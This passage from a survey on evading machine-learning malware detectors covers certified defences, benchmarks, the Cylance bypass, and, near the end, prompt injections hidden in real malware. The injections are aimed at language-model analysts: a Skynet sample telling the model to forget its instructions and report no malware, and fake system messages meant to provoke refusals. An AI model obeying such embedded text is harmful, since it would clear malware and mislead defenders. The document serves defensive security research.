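If the detector flagged the original program, then $f(S)$ was above the threshold $t$. Therefore $f(S') \ge f(S) > t$, and the detector also flags the modified program, no matter how many features the attacker adds or how much the attacker knows about the model.

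The proof holds only if adding content to a file never removes an extracted feature or lowers its value. For example, if a feature measures the share of a file that is code, an attacker can lower it by appending data, so the proof would not apply even with a monotonic classifier.

A monotonic model also can't count anything as evidence that a program is harmless. In the earlier example, the benign API and the benign screen had negative weights, which a monotonic detector would have to raise to at least zero. The malware's score would then stay at 0.8 or more whatever the attacker added. But a legitimate messaging app needs permission to send texts, and its benign features couldn't offset that permission either.

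According to Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, Incer and others reported a drop of about 13% in their detector's detection rate and considered it a trade-off for security. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that this detector had a detection rate over time of 62% on more than 1.1 million programs. In the same paper, monotonic classifiers trained on a small collection of PDFs had an average accuracy of 99% and a false-positive rate below 2%. An ordinary neural network had a false-positive rate of 0.07% on PDFs, so the increase in false positives may be considerable even there.

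Herzog and colleagues measured the cost on Android. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. The white-box attack is a version of the transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and its success rates are averages over the test period:

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotonic |
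|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The attacks used precomputed feature changes without building modified apps. This matters little for the monotonic detectors, since the proof covers every possible addition. The ordinary detectors might do better against real modified apps, because some of those apps wouldn't work.

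Every layer of the neural network needs non-negative weights. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer, the attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower values in earlier layers. Lucas and colleagues had found the same weakness in Windows detectors with a constrained last layer.

MalSets, the new design, loses less accuracy because it constrains only the last step. A network turns each feature into a list of numbers, the detector keeps the largest number in each position, and the last step adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Suppose an app has two features with the lists (3, 0) and (1, 2), so the detector keeps (3, 2). If the attacker adds a feature with the list (2, 5), the detector keeps (3, 5). Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, so the network that produces the lists needs no constraints.

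MalSets can also use features that were absent from its training data, because a text model converts any feature string into numbers. This matters on Android, where 85% of the distinct strings in the test period didn't occur in the training year. Using more features also helps to tell programs apart. A monotonic detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every benign app that contains all of the malicious app's features. By the paper's count, this problem affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it uses all strings.

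The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or hide features, and Herzog and colleagues exclude both from their experiments. They call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. *DroidBreaker* has made progress on it by hiding web addresses and system calls, usually without breaking the app, and hiding features this way can lower a monotonic score.

Behavioural detectors can be monotonic too. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the idea to logs of a running program. Each new entry can only raise the malware score, so an attacker can't hide malicious calls among harmless ones. But a program that detects the sandbox can still keep the malicious calls out of the log.

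Monotonicity is one of several properties that a defender might want to prove. Another is a limit on how much the score can change when the attacker alters one easily changed feature. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen and others train classifiers to satisfy such properties for every possible input. A verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and the training procedure corrects the model until the verifier finds none. Unlike a certificate for one file, the result also applies to future malware. But the proof is about feature vectors, so the defender still has to specify correctly how real edits can change them.

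### Voting on pieces of a file

Detectors that read raw bytes need a different kind of proof. DRSM, a 2023 design by Saha and others, splits a file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a file has 100 chunks and the model labels 70 malicious and 30 benign. An attacker who changes bytes in 19 chunks can switch at most 19 votes, which leaves at least $70 - 19 = 51$ of the 100 votes malicious, but an attacker who changes 20 chunks could force a tie.

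The certificate holds whatever values the attacker writes to the bytes in those 19 chunks. If each chunk has 10,000 bytes, overwriting a continuous stretch of 180,000 bytes affects at most 19 chunks, so it can't reverse the verdict. But the guarantee doesn't cover overwriting just 20 bytes if each is in a different chunk.

Inserting bytes is a bigger problem. If the attacker inserts one byte at the start of the file, every later byte shifts by one position. Each chunk gains a byte at its start and loses one at its end, so all 100 chunks change and the certificate no longer applies. Most votes might stay the same in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

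Appended bytes are easier to handle because the existing chunks keep their positions. If the file fills its 100 chunks exactly, the attacker can add 39 benign chunks and the vote will still be 70 to 69 for malicious. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Gibert and others that certifies robustness to appended bytes and to changes within a patch. A later version by Gibert and others is designed for more general attacks but has no formal certificate.

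Majority voting also works poorly on some malware. If someone hides a small malicious component in a large benign program, only a few chunks may look malicious. The detector would then classify the file as benign even without an adversarial attack, so there would be no correct verdict to certify.

### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (2023) avoids the problem of shifting chunks. It makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes bytes from each, classifies the shortened copies, and takes a vote. Its certificate uses edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. If the certified radius is 100, no combination of up to 100 such edits can change the verdict.

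The proof is easiest to follow when the attacker only replaces bytes. Suppose the method deletes each byte with probability $p$, and the model labels a share $q$ of the shortened copies malicious. The attacker replaces $s$ bytes. With probability $p^s$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the attack then has no effect on the copy. The share of malicious votes for the modified file is therefore at least

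$$q - (1 - p^s)$$

If $p$ is 99.5% and $q$ is 98%, this stays above one half for up to 130 replaced bytes. The argument for inserted bytes is similar, because the deletion can remove them too and leave a copy of the original. In practice, a defender has to estimate $q$ from a limited number of copies, so the certified number is somewhat lower.

The method can certify more edits only by deleting more of the file. Even if every vote is malicious, the certificate needs $p^r > 1/2$ for a radius of $r$ edits. For a file of $n$ bytes, the average number of bytes $k$ left in each copy then has to satisfy approximately

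$$k \cdot r < 0.69\,n$$

To certify robustness against 1,000 edits to a file of one million bytes, the model would have to detect malware from copies averaging fewer than 700 bytes.

### A feature-space certificate from 2026

Giri and colleagues apply smoothing to 2,381 features of Windows programs instead of raw bytes. For each file, they make 50 altered feature vectors, in which they set some groups of features to zero and add random noise to a few of the others. A majority vote decides the label. They then calculate a certified radius

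$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_{\text{lower}}$ is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 votes and noise of 0.3 give a radius of about 0.23.

This formula comes from earlier work on images by Cohen and others, and its proof requires random noise on every feature. Giri and colleagues add noise to only 10% of the features not set to zero. With 20% of the groups set to zero, a given feature reaches the model unchanged in about 72% of the copies. In principle, a tiny change in that feature could change the model's output on all of those copies and reverse the majority. The formula therefore doesn't prove what the paper claims.

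The radius would be small even if the proof were valid. With 50 votes and noise of 0.3, a unanimous vote gives a radius just under 0.3. The original feature set includes the file's size in bytes, and the paper mentions no rescaling. Without rescaling, adding one byte would move the vector by at least 1, outside the certified region.

The experiments also provide little evidence about real attacks. When the researchers rewrote malware with an automatic tool, the undefended detector caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only after they also added artificial noise to the features, and the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) used the same kind of rewriting tool on a detector that turns programs into images, and the changes were too small to mislead that detector either. Compressing the programs with a standard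 packer lowered the detector's accuracy considerably.

### Certified changes and real rewritings

Most rewrites in the attack experiments are far larger than the changes that byte certificates cover. Lucas and colleagues limited their smallest code-moving attack to a budget of 1% of the file's size. In a program of 300,000 bytes, this attack could overwrite 3,000 bytes and insert another 3,000 elsewhere, or 6,000 edits in total. To certify a model against that many edits, random deletion would have to leave about 35 bytes in each copy the model sees.

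Chunk voting doesn't cover this attack either. The attack can modify 89% of the functions in an average program, so its changes can reach most chunks that contain code. MalGuise can do the same if it reroutes calls in several parts of a file, although its smallest attacks change only a few places. Those attacks also add code, which can move later parts of the file.

A monotonic detector's guarantee covers additions of any size, including the Android transplants, but it doesn't cover encrypting even a single web address, as *DroidBreaker* might do.

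A detector can still catch attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. Lucas and colleagues, who used no certificate, randomly replaced a quarter of the instruction bytes with zeros before classification. This cut their strongest attack's success rate from 83–100% to 0–20%, and accuracy on the original files fell only slightly, to 94% for one of the detectors. They expect that an attacker could adapt by looking for programs that evade the model under many different random choices of which bytes to zero.

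## Shared benchmarks and competitions

When each team designs its own tests, the results are hard to compare, as the conflicting figures for the SRL attack showed. A shared benchmark tests every detector on the same data and against the same attacks. A competition can also bring in outside attackers, who may try methods the defenders never considered.

### Outside attackers

Microsoft's Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition of 2020 had two rounds. Defenders first submitted detectors of Windows malware. Each detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware with at most 1% false positives, and return a verdict within five seconds. The organisers checked this on files the defenders had never seen. Attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past the detectors, which returned only verdicts. They could edit the programs freely, but the organisers ran the edited versions to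 check that they still behaved like the originals.

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defence, which combined several models, one of them monotonic, that used different features, with signatures and checks for content in unused parts of the file. It also compared each new file with those it had already flagged. It labelled a file malicious if any component raised an alarm. Of the altered files that passed the organisers' checks, 23% evaded this defence, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for a baseline.

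The 23% evasion rate is an average over five attacking teams. One team evaded the winning defence with all 50 of its programs by hiding the malicious payload from static analysis. Another succeeded with 18% of its programs. If every team submitted 50 working programs, these two results would bring the average to about 24%, so the other three teams must have evaded it with almost none of theirs. A defender who expects to face an attacker as good as the best team should plan for a 100% evasion rate.

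The successful team needed only 741 queries because it practised on its own models first. Quiring and colleagues note that most of the attacks drew on malware expertise and did little to exploit the learning method. A study that only optimised edits against the model could have missed the most damaging attack.

### The Android competition

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition for a 2025 conference on secure machine learning. According to the official announcement, ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, entrants trained detectors on the same dataset, evaluated them with the organisers' code, and submitted the results.

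The training set had 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 90% of them benign. The first two tracks tested detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and allowed at most 1% false positives.

In the first track, the attack modified feature vectors. Each app had 1,461,078 binary features of the kind DREBIN uses, and a genetic algorithm could change up to 25, 50 or 100 of them. The algorithm received the detector's score after each attempt. It could add some types of feature but not remove them.

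*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) won this track. It uses two neural networks with the same architecture. Both received adversarial training on altered vectors, but the first received much more of it. The first network also learned from softened labels, which mix the true answer with another model's estimate.

In DeepTrust, a malware score of at least 0.78 from the first network is final. Otherwise, a score of at least 0.5 from the second network is final. If neither score reaches its threshold, an outlier detector trained on benign apps determines which network's score counts. To evade DeepTrust, an app must therefore score below both thresholds.

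The attacker sees only the score that the detector bases its decision on. While that score comes from the first network, the attacker can't tell how an edit affects the second network's score. If the detector averaged the two scores, the attacker could lower the average step by step.

The results support this design. After 100 changes to the malware, DeepTrust detected 19.9% of it with just under 1% false positives, while the first network alone detected 12.4% with 1.7% false positives. A separate comparison with averaging is harder to interpret because the versions had different false-positive rates. In one case, the sequence detected 40% of the malware after 25 changes and the average detected 21%, but the sequence also flagged three times as many benign apps.

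The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught. SVM-CB is a linear model that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT updates a neural network on new data while training it to keep its earlier correct answers.

| Detector | No attack | Vectors, 25 changes | Vectors, 50 changes | Vectors, 100 changes | Real apps, up to 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
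| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

After 100 changes, DeepTrust detected 266% more malware than Sec-SVM, the next best. It still missed four fifths of the malware.

### Do the rankings agree?

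The last column comes from the second track, in which the attacker edited real apps. The attacker did not know the model or its features but could use the detector's score during the search. Before the search, a tool discarded any edit that it could not apply or that stopped the app from building. Building is only the first of the five levels of testing described earlier, so some of the evasive apps may not run.

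Every detector did better on real apps than on vectors with 100 changes, as one would expect if many of the altered vectors don't correspond to any app the attacker can build. The difference was about 4 percentage points for DREBIN, 36 for C-PCT and 58 for DeepTrust.

The rankings agree only in part. DeepTrust has the highest detection rate on both tracks and DREBIN the lowest, but C-PCT moves from fourth place to second. C-PCT was the best official entrant on the second track, because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested DeepTrust on that track without entering it. They don't explain C-PCT's improvement. Perhaps C-PCT relies on features that the available edits to real apps can't easily change.

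The attack on real apps got only about 8 of the 979 detected apps past DeepTrust. This may reflect real robustness, but the search may also have had too little feedback to succeed, because DeepTrust reveals only one network's score at a time.

A third track measured how well detectors classify newer apps when nobody attacks them. DREBIN, which did worst under attack, came first with an average F1 score of 0.79, followed by DeepTrust with 0.78. SVM-CB, which was designed for this problem, scored 0.76, and C-PCT came last with 0.62.

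### EXE-Bench: accuracy, age, attacks and speed

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert et al., 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors. One uses decision trees with expert-designed features, five are neural networks that read raw bytes, and the other 24 are versions of four of these networks with a certified defence, such as chunk voting or random deletion. All were trained on the same set of about 750,000 files from 2017 or earlier.

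Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1. $P$ is its F1 score on a random test set, and $T$ is its F1 score on files from 2019 to 2022. $R$ measures how much malware it still detects as attackers change more bytes. If classifying a file takes $t$ seconds on an ordinary processor, the speed score is $I = e^{-t}$. The overall score is the average:

$$S = \frac{P + T + R + I}{4}$$

The attacks overwrite an obsolete part of the file header, insert content before the first section, or add sections from benign programs. A genetic algorithm chooses the content with up to 500 queries. Some of the results were:

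| Detector | Random test | Later files | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, expert features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, chunk voting | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

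MalConv does as well as the decision trees on the random test, but much worse on later files and under attack. BBDnn is a small network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. This may explain its good result under attack, since much of the added content falls outside that range. An attacker who knew this could concentrate on the part that BBDnn reads.

The certified defences made BBDnn less robust to these attacks. The attacks can add megabytes, far more than the certificates cover, and with chunk voting the added benign content also gets votes. Attacking the certified models directly would have taken too many resources, so Ponte and colleagues reused files made to evade other detectors. This favours the certified models, which makes their poor results more convincing. The benchmark also leaves out adversarially trained models because they would have required too many resources.

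The overall ranking depends heavily on the weight given to speed. BBDnn with random deletion has a speed score of 0.05 because it takes about three seconds per file, while the decision trees take about 0.14 seconds. Without the speed score, the random-deletion version rises from 22nd place to 4th. A company that scans files overnight might reasonably prefer that ranking.

The robustness score is the area under a curve of detection against the number of changed bytes. This choice gives very little weight to changes of a few kilobytes when the curve extends to megabytes. Unlike MalGuise, none of the attacks rewrites a program's working instructions.

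### Several stages of detection

Antivirus products usually combine several detectors. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) build such a system with three stages. Signature matching runs first and takes hundredths of a second, followed by a static model based on decision trees. A neural network then examines a record of the program's behavior in an emulator, which takes about eight seconds to produce.

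In the standard version, every file that the first two stages don't flag goes to the emulator, including nearly all benign software. Filtered versions skip the emulator when the static model is confident. If the model estimates the probability of malware as $p$, the system labels the file "benign" when $p \le \delta$ and "malicious" when $p \ge 1-\delta$, and sends it to the emulator otherwise.

The researchers tested 37 versions with different filters and training data. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. One of the fastest filtered versions still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate near 1%.

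Under attack, the standard version was the most robust overall. The attacker in this experiment adds benign sections or padding to malware and succeeds if any of the available edits works. Filtering makes evasion easier. With the widest filter, $\delta$ is about 0.037, so an attacker who gets the static model's estimate below 3.7% avoids the emulator entirely. The standard version would still run the same file in the emulator.

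The extra stages provided less protection than their number suggests. Signatures stopped about 75% of attacks on the standard version when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker could avoid content that triggers them. The emulator stage helped only when its network had trained on all 67,611 reports. In the fastest version to train, the network had only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

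Attacks also slowed the system down, even when they failed, because more malware reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit this to overload a detector.

None of the attacks targeted the emulator stage or used feedback from the whole system. The researchers made files that evaded the early stages or a substitute, then tested them on the full system. They acknowledge that an attacker who optimised against the whole system would do at least as well, so the measured robustness is an upper limit.

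### Random splits and changing malware

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that unrealistic test data had inflated the published results of Android malware detectors. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so when researchers split a collection at random, the training set is likely to contain a relative of almost every malicious app in the test set. A deployed detector, however, has to recognise families that didn't exist when it was trained.

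In the extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With random splits, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.85. Training on apps from 2014 and testing on those from the next four years lowered the score to 0.47. For DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

The proportion of malware in the test set also affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. On 100 malicious and 900 benign apps, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alarms are correct. On 900 malicious and 100 benign apps, over 99% are correct.

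Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or the model may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

In the Android competition, the training apps are older than the test apps, even in the tracks with attacks. EXE-Bench uses later files for its time score, but its attacks start from malware in the random test set. Its robustness scores therefore apply to malware from the same period as the training data, and the ranking might differ for attacks that start from newer malware.

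The result of a test on later data can depend on how the benchmark weights, dates and collects its files. The Android competition gives each test period equal weight. Ponte and colleagues object that a period with very few files can distort the average, so EXE-Bench weights periods by their number of files. As a result, the first four months of 2022 account for about 43% of its time score. That period has many files because of how they were collected, so its weight doesn't reflect its importance to users. EXE-Bench also dates files by their internal timestamps, which malware authors can forge. Its later files come from a different collection, so the passage of time may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

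### Attacks that defenders know in advance

Entrants in the Android competition had the organisers' attack code. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used the attack to choose how to train their networks, by looking for the settings that maximised

$$J = \max\left(0, \frac{\mathrm{TNR} - 0.95}{0.05}\right)\left(D_0 D_{25} D_{50} D_{100}\right)^{1/4}$$

TNR is the share of benign apps that the detector labels correctly, and $D_k$ is the share of malware that it catches after up to $k$ changes by this attack. The values of $k$ are the budgets that the competition used for scoring. The search used validation apps, so it fit the settings to the attack but not to the test apps. This is sensible in a competition, and a defender should prepare for known attacks, but it makes the score less informative about unfamiliar ones.

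An adaptive attacker studies a particular detector and chooses whichever attack works best against it. If $D_A(h)$ is the share of malware that detector $h$ catches under attack $A$, the detection rate against this attacker is

$$\min_A D_A(h) \le D_{A_0}(h)$$

where $A_0$ is the benchmark's attack and the minimum covers every attack within the same limits. The benchmark result is therefore only an upper limit on how well the detector would do. Comparing two upper limits doesn't establish which detector is better. DeepTrust caught 77.7% of the malware on the real-app track and C-PCT caught 35.8%, but an attack designed for DeepTrust could reverse their order. For instance, an attacker could train copies of both of DeepTrust's networks and look for edits that lower both scores at once.

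Low scores are more conclusive than high ones, so a benchmark can rule out weak detectors even when it can't identify the strongest one. DREBIN caught only 3.8% of the malware on the same track. An adaptive attacker could reuse the same edits, so DREBIN's detection rate against such an attacker can't be higher than 3.8% if the modified apps work.

A competition could test adaptation more directly by freezing the detectors, giving several teams full knowledge of each design, and ranking each detector by the most successful attack against it. The 2020 competition came closer to this than the later benchmarks, because its attackers started after the defenders had finished. However, the attackers saw only the detectors' verdicts, and the ranking averaged results over the teams.

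## Evidence from deployed security systems and real attackers

Outsiders learn about attacks on deployed detectors from public scanning services, researchers who test commercial products, and security companies that analyse the malware they catch. This evidence is less complete than the results of a benchmark, where the organisers decide what attackers may do and count how often they succeed, because criminals choose their own methods and don't publish their success rates. It also overrepresents failed attacks, since malware that nobody notices is never reported.

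### What VirusTotal can show

Researchers often end an attack study by uploading the modified files to VirusTotal and counting the engines that still flag them. A lower count shows that some engines relied on something the edit changed, but those engines may not have been using a learned model, since even re-signing an Android app without changing its code lowers the count.

The average count is also hard to convert into a risk, because a victim usually runs one product, which either flags the file or doesn't. Engines can also share technology. If 40 of 70 engines flag a file and ten of those 40 license the same scanning technology, an edit that defeats that one technology lowers the count from 40 to 30.

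A company's engine on VirusTotal can be weaker or stricter than the product it sells. The installed product may monitor a program while it runs, look up the file's reputation online and block known malicious web addresses, whereas VirusTotal's engines mostly examine a stored file. But a company can set its VirusTotal engine to flag files more readily than customers would tolerate, since a false alarm there doesn't delete a user's files.

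VirusTotal's results can differ sharply from those of the scanner on a user's computer. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac implant, a program that gives an intruder lasting access to a computer, which someone uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May. By early June, Apple had added a rule for it to XProtect, the scanner built into macOS, but VirusTotal's static engines still did not detect it in late June. A researcher who looked only at VirusTotal would have recorded a complete evasion. However, Apple's rule matches a fingerprint of that exact file, so changing a single byte would get past it.

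VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security companies, so an engine that misses a file may have a signature for it within days. Attack studies usually compare old malware, which the companies have had years to study, with a modified version created on the day of the test. Part of the drop in detections may occur just because the file is new.

Attackers who test their malware on VirusTotal give defenders a copy each time. Some seem to accept this. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a series of slightly different samples of one malware family. A single VirusTotal user had submitted them all, possibly to test antivirus products.

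Research labs also rely on VirusTotal to decide which programs are malicious. Scano and colleagues, for example, labeled a program malicious if more than four engines flagged it. This makes the evidence circular. Suppose every engine misses the same 100 apps in a collection of 1,000 malicious ones, so those 100 are labeled benign. A new model that correctly flags them is scored as having 100 false alarms, while a model that copies the engines' mistakes has none.

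An attack on such a model and a later test on VirusTotal are not independent, because the model was trained to imitate the engines. The attack can also corrupt future training data. If it reduces the number of engines that flag an app from 20 to three, the app no longer counts as malicious under the rule. If no engine flags the app, another lab may label it benign when training its next model. Waiting several months before labelling gives the engines time to detect malware they first missed, but it doesn't help with malware that no one ever finds.

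### The Cylance bypass

The clearest public case of someone defeating a deployed learned model is from July 2019 and involved CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program that BlackBerry's Cylance division sold to companies. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how the security firm's researchers made the product accept known malware by adding text to the end of the files.

The product kept its model on the customer's computer, so the researchers could study the scoring code and score as many files as they liked. They found that the extractor turned each file into about 7,000 features. A neural network converted these into 256 numbers, then into another 256, and finally into one score. The product's log showed this score on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). A separate mechanism could override the score if a file closely resembled an entry on a short list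 of exceptions.

The researchers first considered making malware resemble one of the exceptions, but gave this up because the comparison used thousands of features, some very hard to change. However, the list of exceptions included a popular online game, and they guessed that Cylance had also retrained the main model to accept it. Many of the model's features depended only on which text strings a file contained. The researchers therefore took the strings from the game's program file and appended them to a copy of Mimikatz, a tool that intruders use to steal passwords, which raised the copy's score from −852 to 999.

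The appended text, like the unused bytes in the earlier attacks on Windows files, has few side effects. The researchers had full access to the model but computed no gradient. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about one week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. A monotonic detector would have resisted this edit.

Skylight Cyber got all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019 past the model. In a larger test on 384 malicious files, the model labelled 88.5% benign when the researchers appended the text more than once. That percentage counts any files the product already missed as successes, whereas the usual attack success rate excludes them. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, gives the reported rate as about 85%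 and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Neither company explained the gap, though different samples could account for it.

The companies also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. BlackBerry (2019) denied that it was universal and said that it defeated one of several components in certain circumstances. The product also had memory protection and controls on scripts and devices. But Skylight Cyber had run modified malware on virtual machines with the product installed, and reported that no other component blocked it. Its post doesn't give the number of programs tested or compare their behaviour with that of the originals. The method failed on more than a tenth of the files, so "universal" was too strong, but a 50% success rate for an edit that takes no skill is still a serious failure of the product.

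BlackBerry's fix had three parts, each similar to a defence from the research literature. The company added checks for tampering to the program that extracts the features, made the model detect when some features carry disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar bypasses harder to find. It also thought that attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, although it based this on attacks against image models and knew of no public evidence about program files. Later experiments with rewritten Windows programs support its judgement.

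In September 2019, BlackBerry (2019) published the result of a retest it had requested from the testing firm SE Labs. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight Cyber's technique and some others, and the updated CylancePROTECT caught every variation. BlackBerry's summary gives neither the number of files nor the false-positive rate. The same month, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, a separate product. Skylight Cyber couldn't check the company edition, so its finding doesn't conflict with BlackBerry's.

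The case shows that a competent outsider could defeat a widely sold model in days, but none of these accounts reports that criminals used the bypass.

### Messages to AI analysts

Some security companies now ask a language model to read suspicious code and explain what it does. A malware writer can put text in the program that the computer ignores but the model may take as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Since June 2025, security companies have found several such messages in real malware:

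| Malware | What the message is meant to do | Evidence of real use | Evidence that the message worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet (June 2025) | make the model report no malware | none; the program looks unfinished | failed against two models |
| FRUITSHELL (2025) | get past AI-based detection or analysis | seen in operations | none reported |
| Fake npm plugin (November 2025) | persuade the model that the code is legitimate | available to the public for nearly two years | not known |
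| Hades packages (June 2026) | make the model refuse to continue | published in public registries | none reported |
| macOS.Gaslight (June 2026) | make the model stop or refuse | linked to a known group of attackers | none reported |

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the Skynet sample, which someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal. The sample contained a message instructing the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored the message and went on analysing the code. Check Point Research doesn't say how often it repeated the test, and the models other companies use for malware analysis might have responded differently. The sample also contained poorly made opaque predicates, which the researchers describe as a mostly academic idea that criminals occasionally adopt.

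FRUITSHELL is a publicly available program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that it has been used in real operations and contains prompts meant to fool AI-based security tools. Its use in those operations does not show that the prompts worked.

Koi Security's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* (2025) found a similar message in a package on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install shared code. The package imitated a popular plugin and stole passwords and keys from any computer it was installed on. The message, an unused line of text, claimed that the code was legitimate and had passed internal tests. Koi Security says it doesn't know whether the message ever fooled a security tool. Under the problem-space constraints, the message counts as an artifact, because Koi Security's own scanner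 flagged the latest version of the package on account of it.

OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, recorded the package as malicious on 20 February 2024. But according to Koi Security, the databases listed only one version, so later versions with the same malicious code carried no warning, and npm removed none of them. The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads, though mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so this isn't the number of victims. Changing the version number clearly helped this attacker more than the message is known to have done.

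The 2026 messages have a different aim, apparently to make a language model refuse to read the rest of the program. The Hades packages were part of a wave of credential-stealing software in npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. SC Media, citing an analysis by the security company Socket, reports that the stealing program began with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes the same analysis, in which Socket calls the message a practical trick against careless systems and says that conventional static detection still works.

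macOS.Gaslight used 38 fabricated system messages, which warned of expired credentials, exhausted memory and repeated failures. The text copied the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the sample, so that a model might believe its session had broken down. SentinelLABS links the implant to North Korea with high confidence, but it reports no test of the messages on a model.

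A refusal helps the attacker if the analysis system treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result, because the malware then gets through. If the system instead sends every unfinished case to a person, the message makes the malware more conspicuous. A system that reads 10,000 packages a day and fails to finish 1% of them would send human analysts 100 cases a day, which is manageable.

The lack of a confirmed success offers little reassurance, since the Skynet test used only two models from spring 2025 and one clumsy message. In the laboratory, Sun and colleagues found that a comment imitating a detector's answer could hide most of the flaws the detector had flagged. Defenders could remove comments and unused text before a model reads the code, but this wouldn't remove a message that the program also uses for something else. SentinelLABS recommends treating everything in a sample as hostile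 data and keeping it away from the model where possible.

### Malware that a language model rewrites

Malware writers have long used programs that change their own code to escape signatures. A language model could in principle make these changes more varied. The best-documented attempt is PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in June 2025. It prompts Google's Gemini model for new code to avoid antivirus software. One version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program while keeping the instructions for the next rewrite.

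In the first version of PROMPTFLUX, the developer had disabled the function that replaces the program's code, and Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no sign that the program could compromise a computer. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. HONESTCUE, the family with the single VirusTotal submitter, requests the code for its next stage from Gemini and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. The group thinks HONESTCUE is probably a proof of concept. As of February 2026, it had not seen any experimental technique of this kind fundamentally change the threat.

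By May 2026, attackers were using a simpler method in real operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) analyses CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that attackers linked to Russia have used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless filler code that a language model apparently wrote. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and comments in CANFAIL's code explain which blocks are unused.

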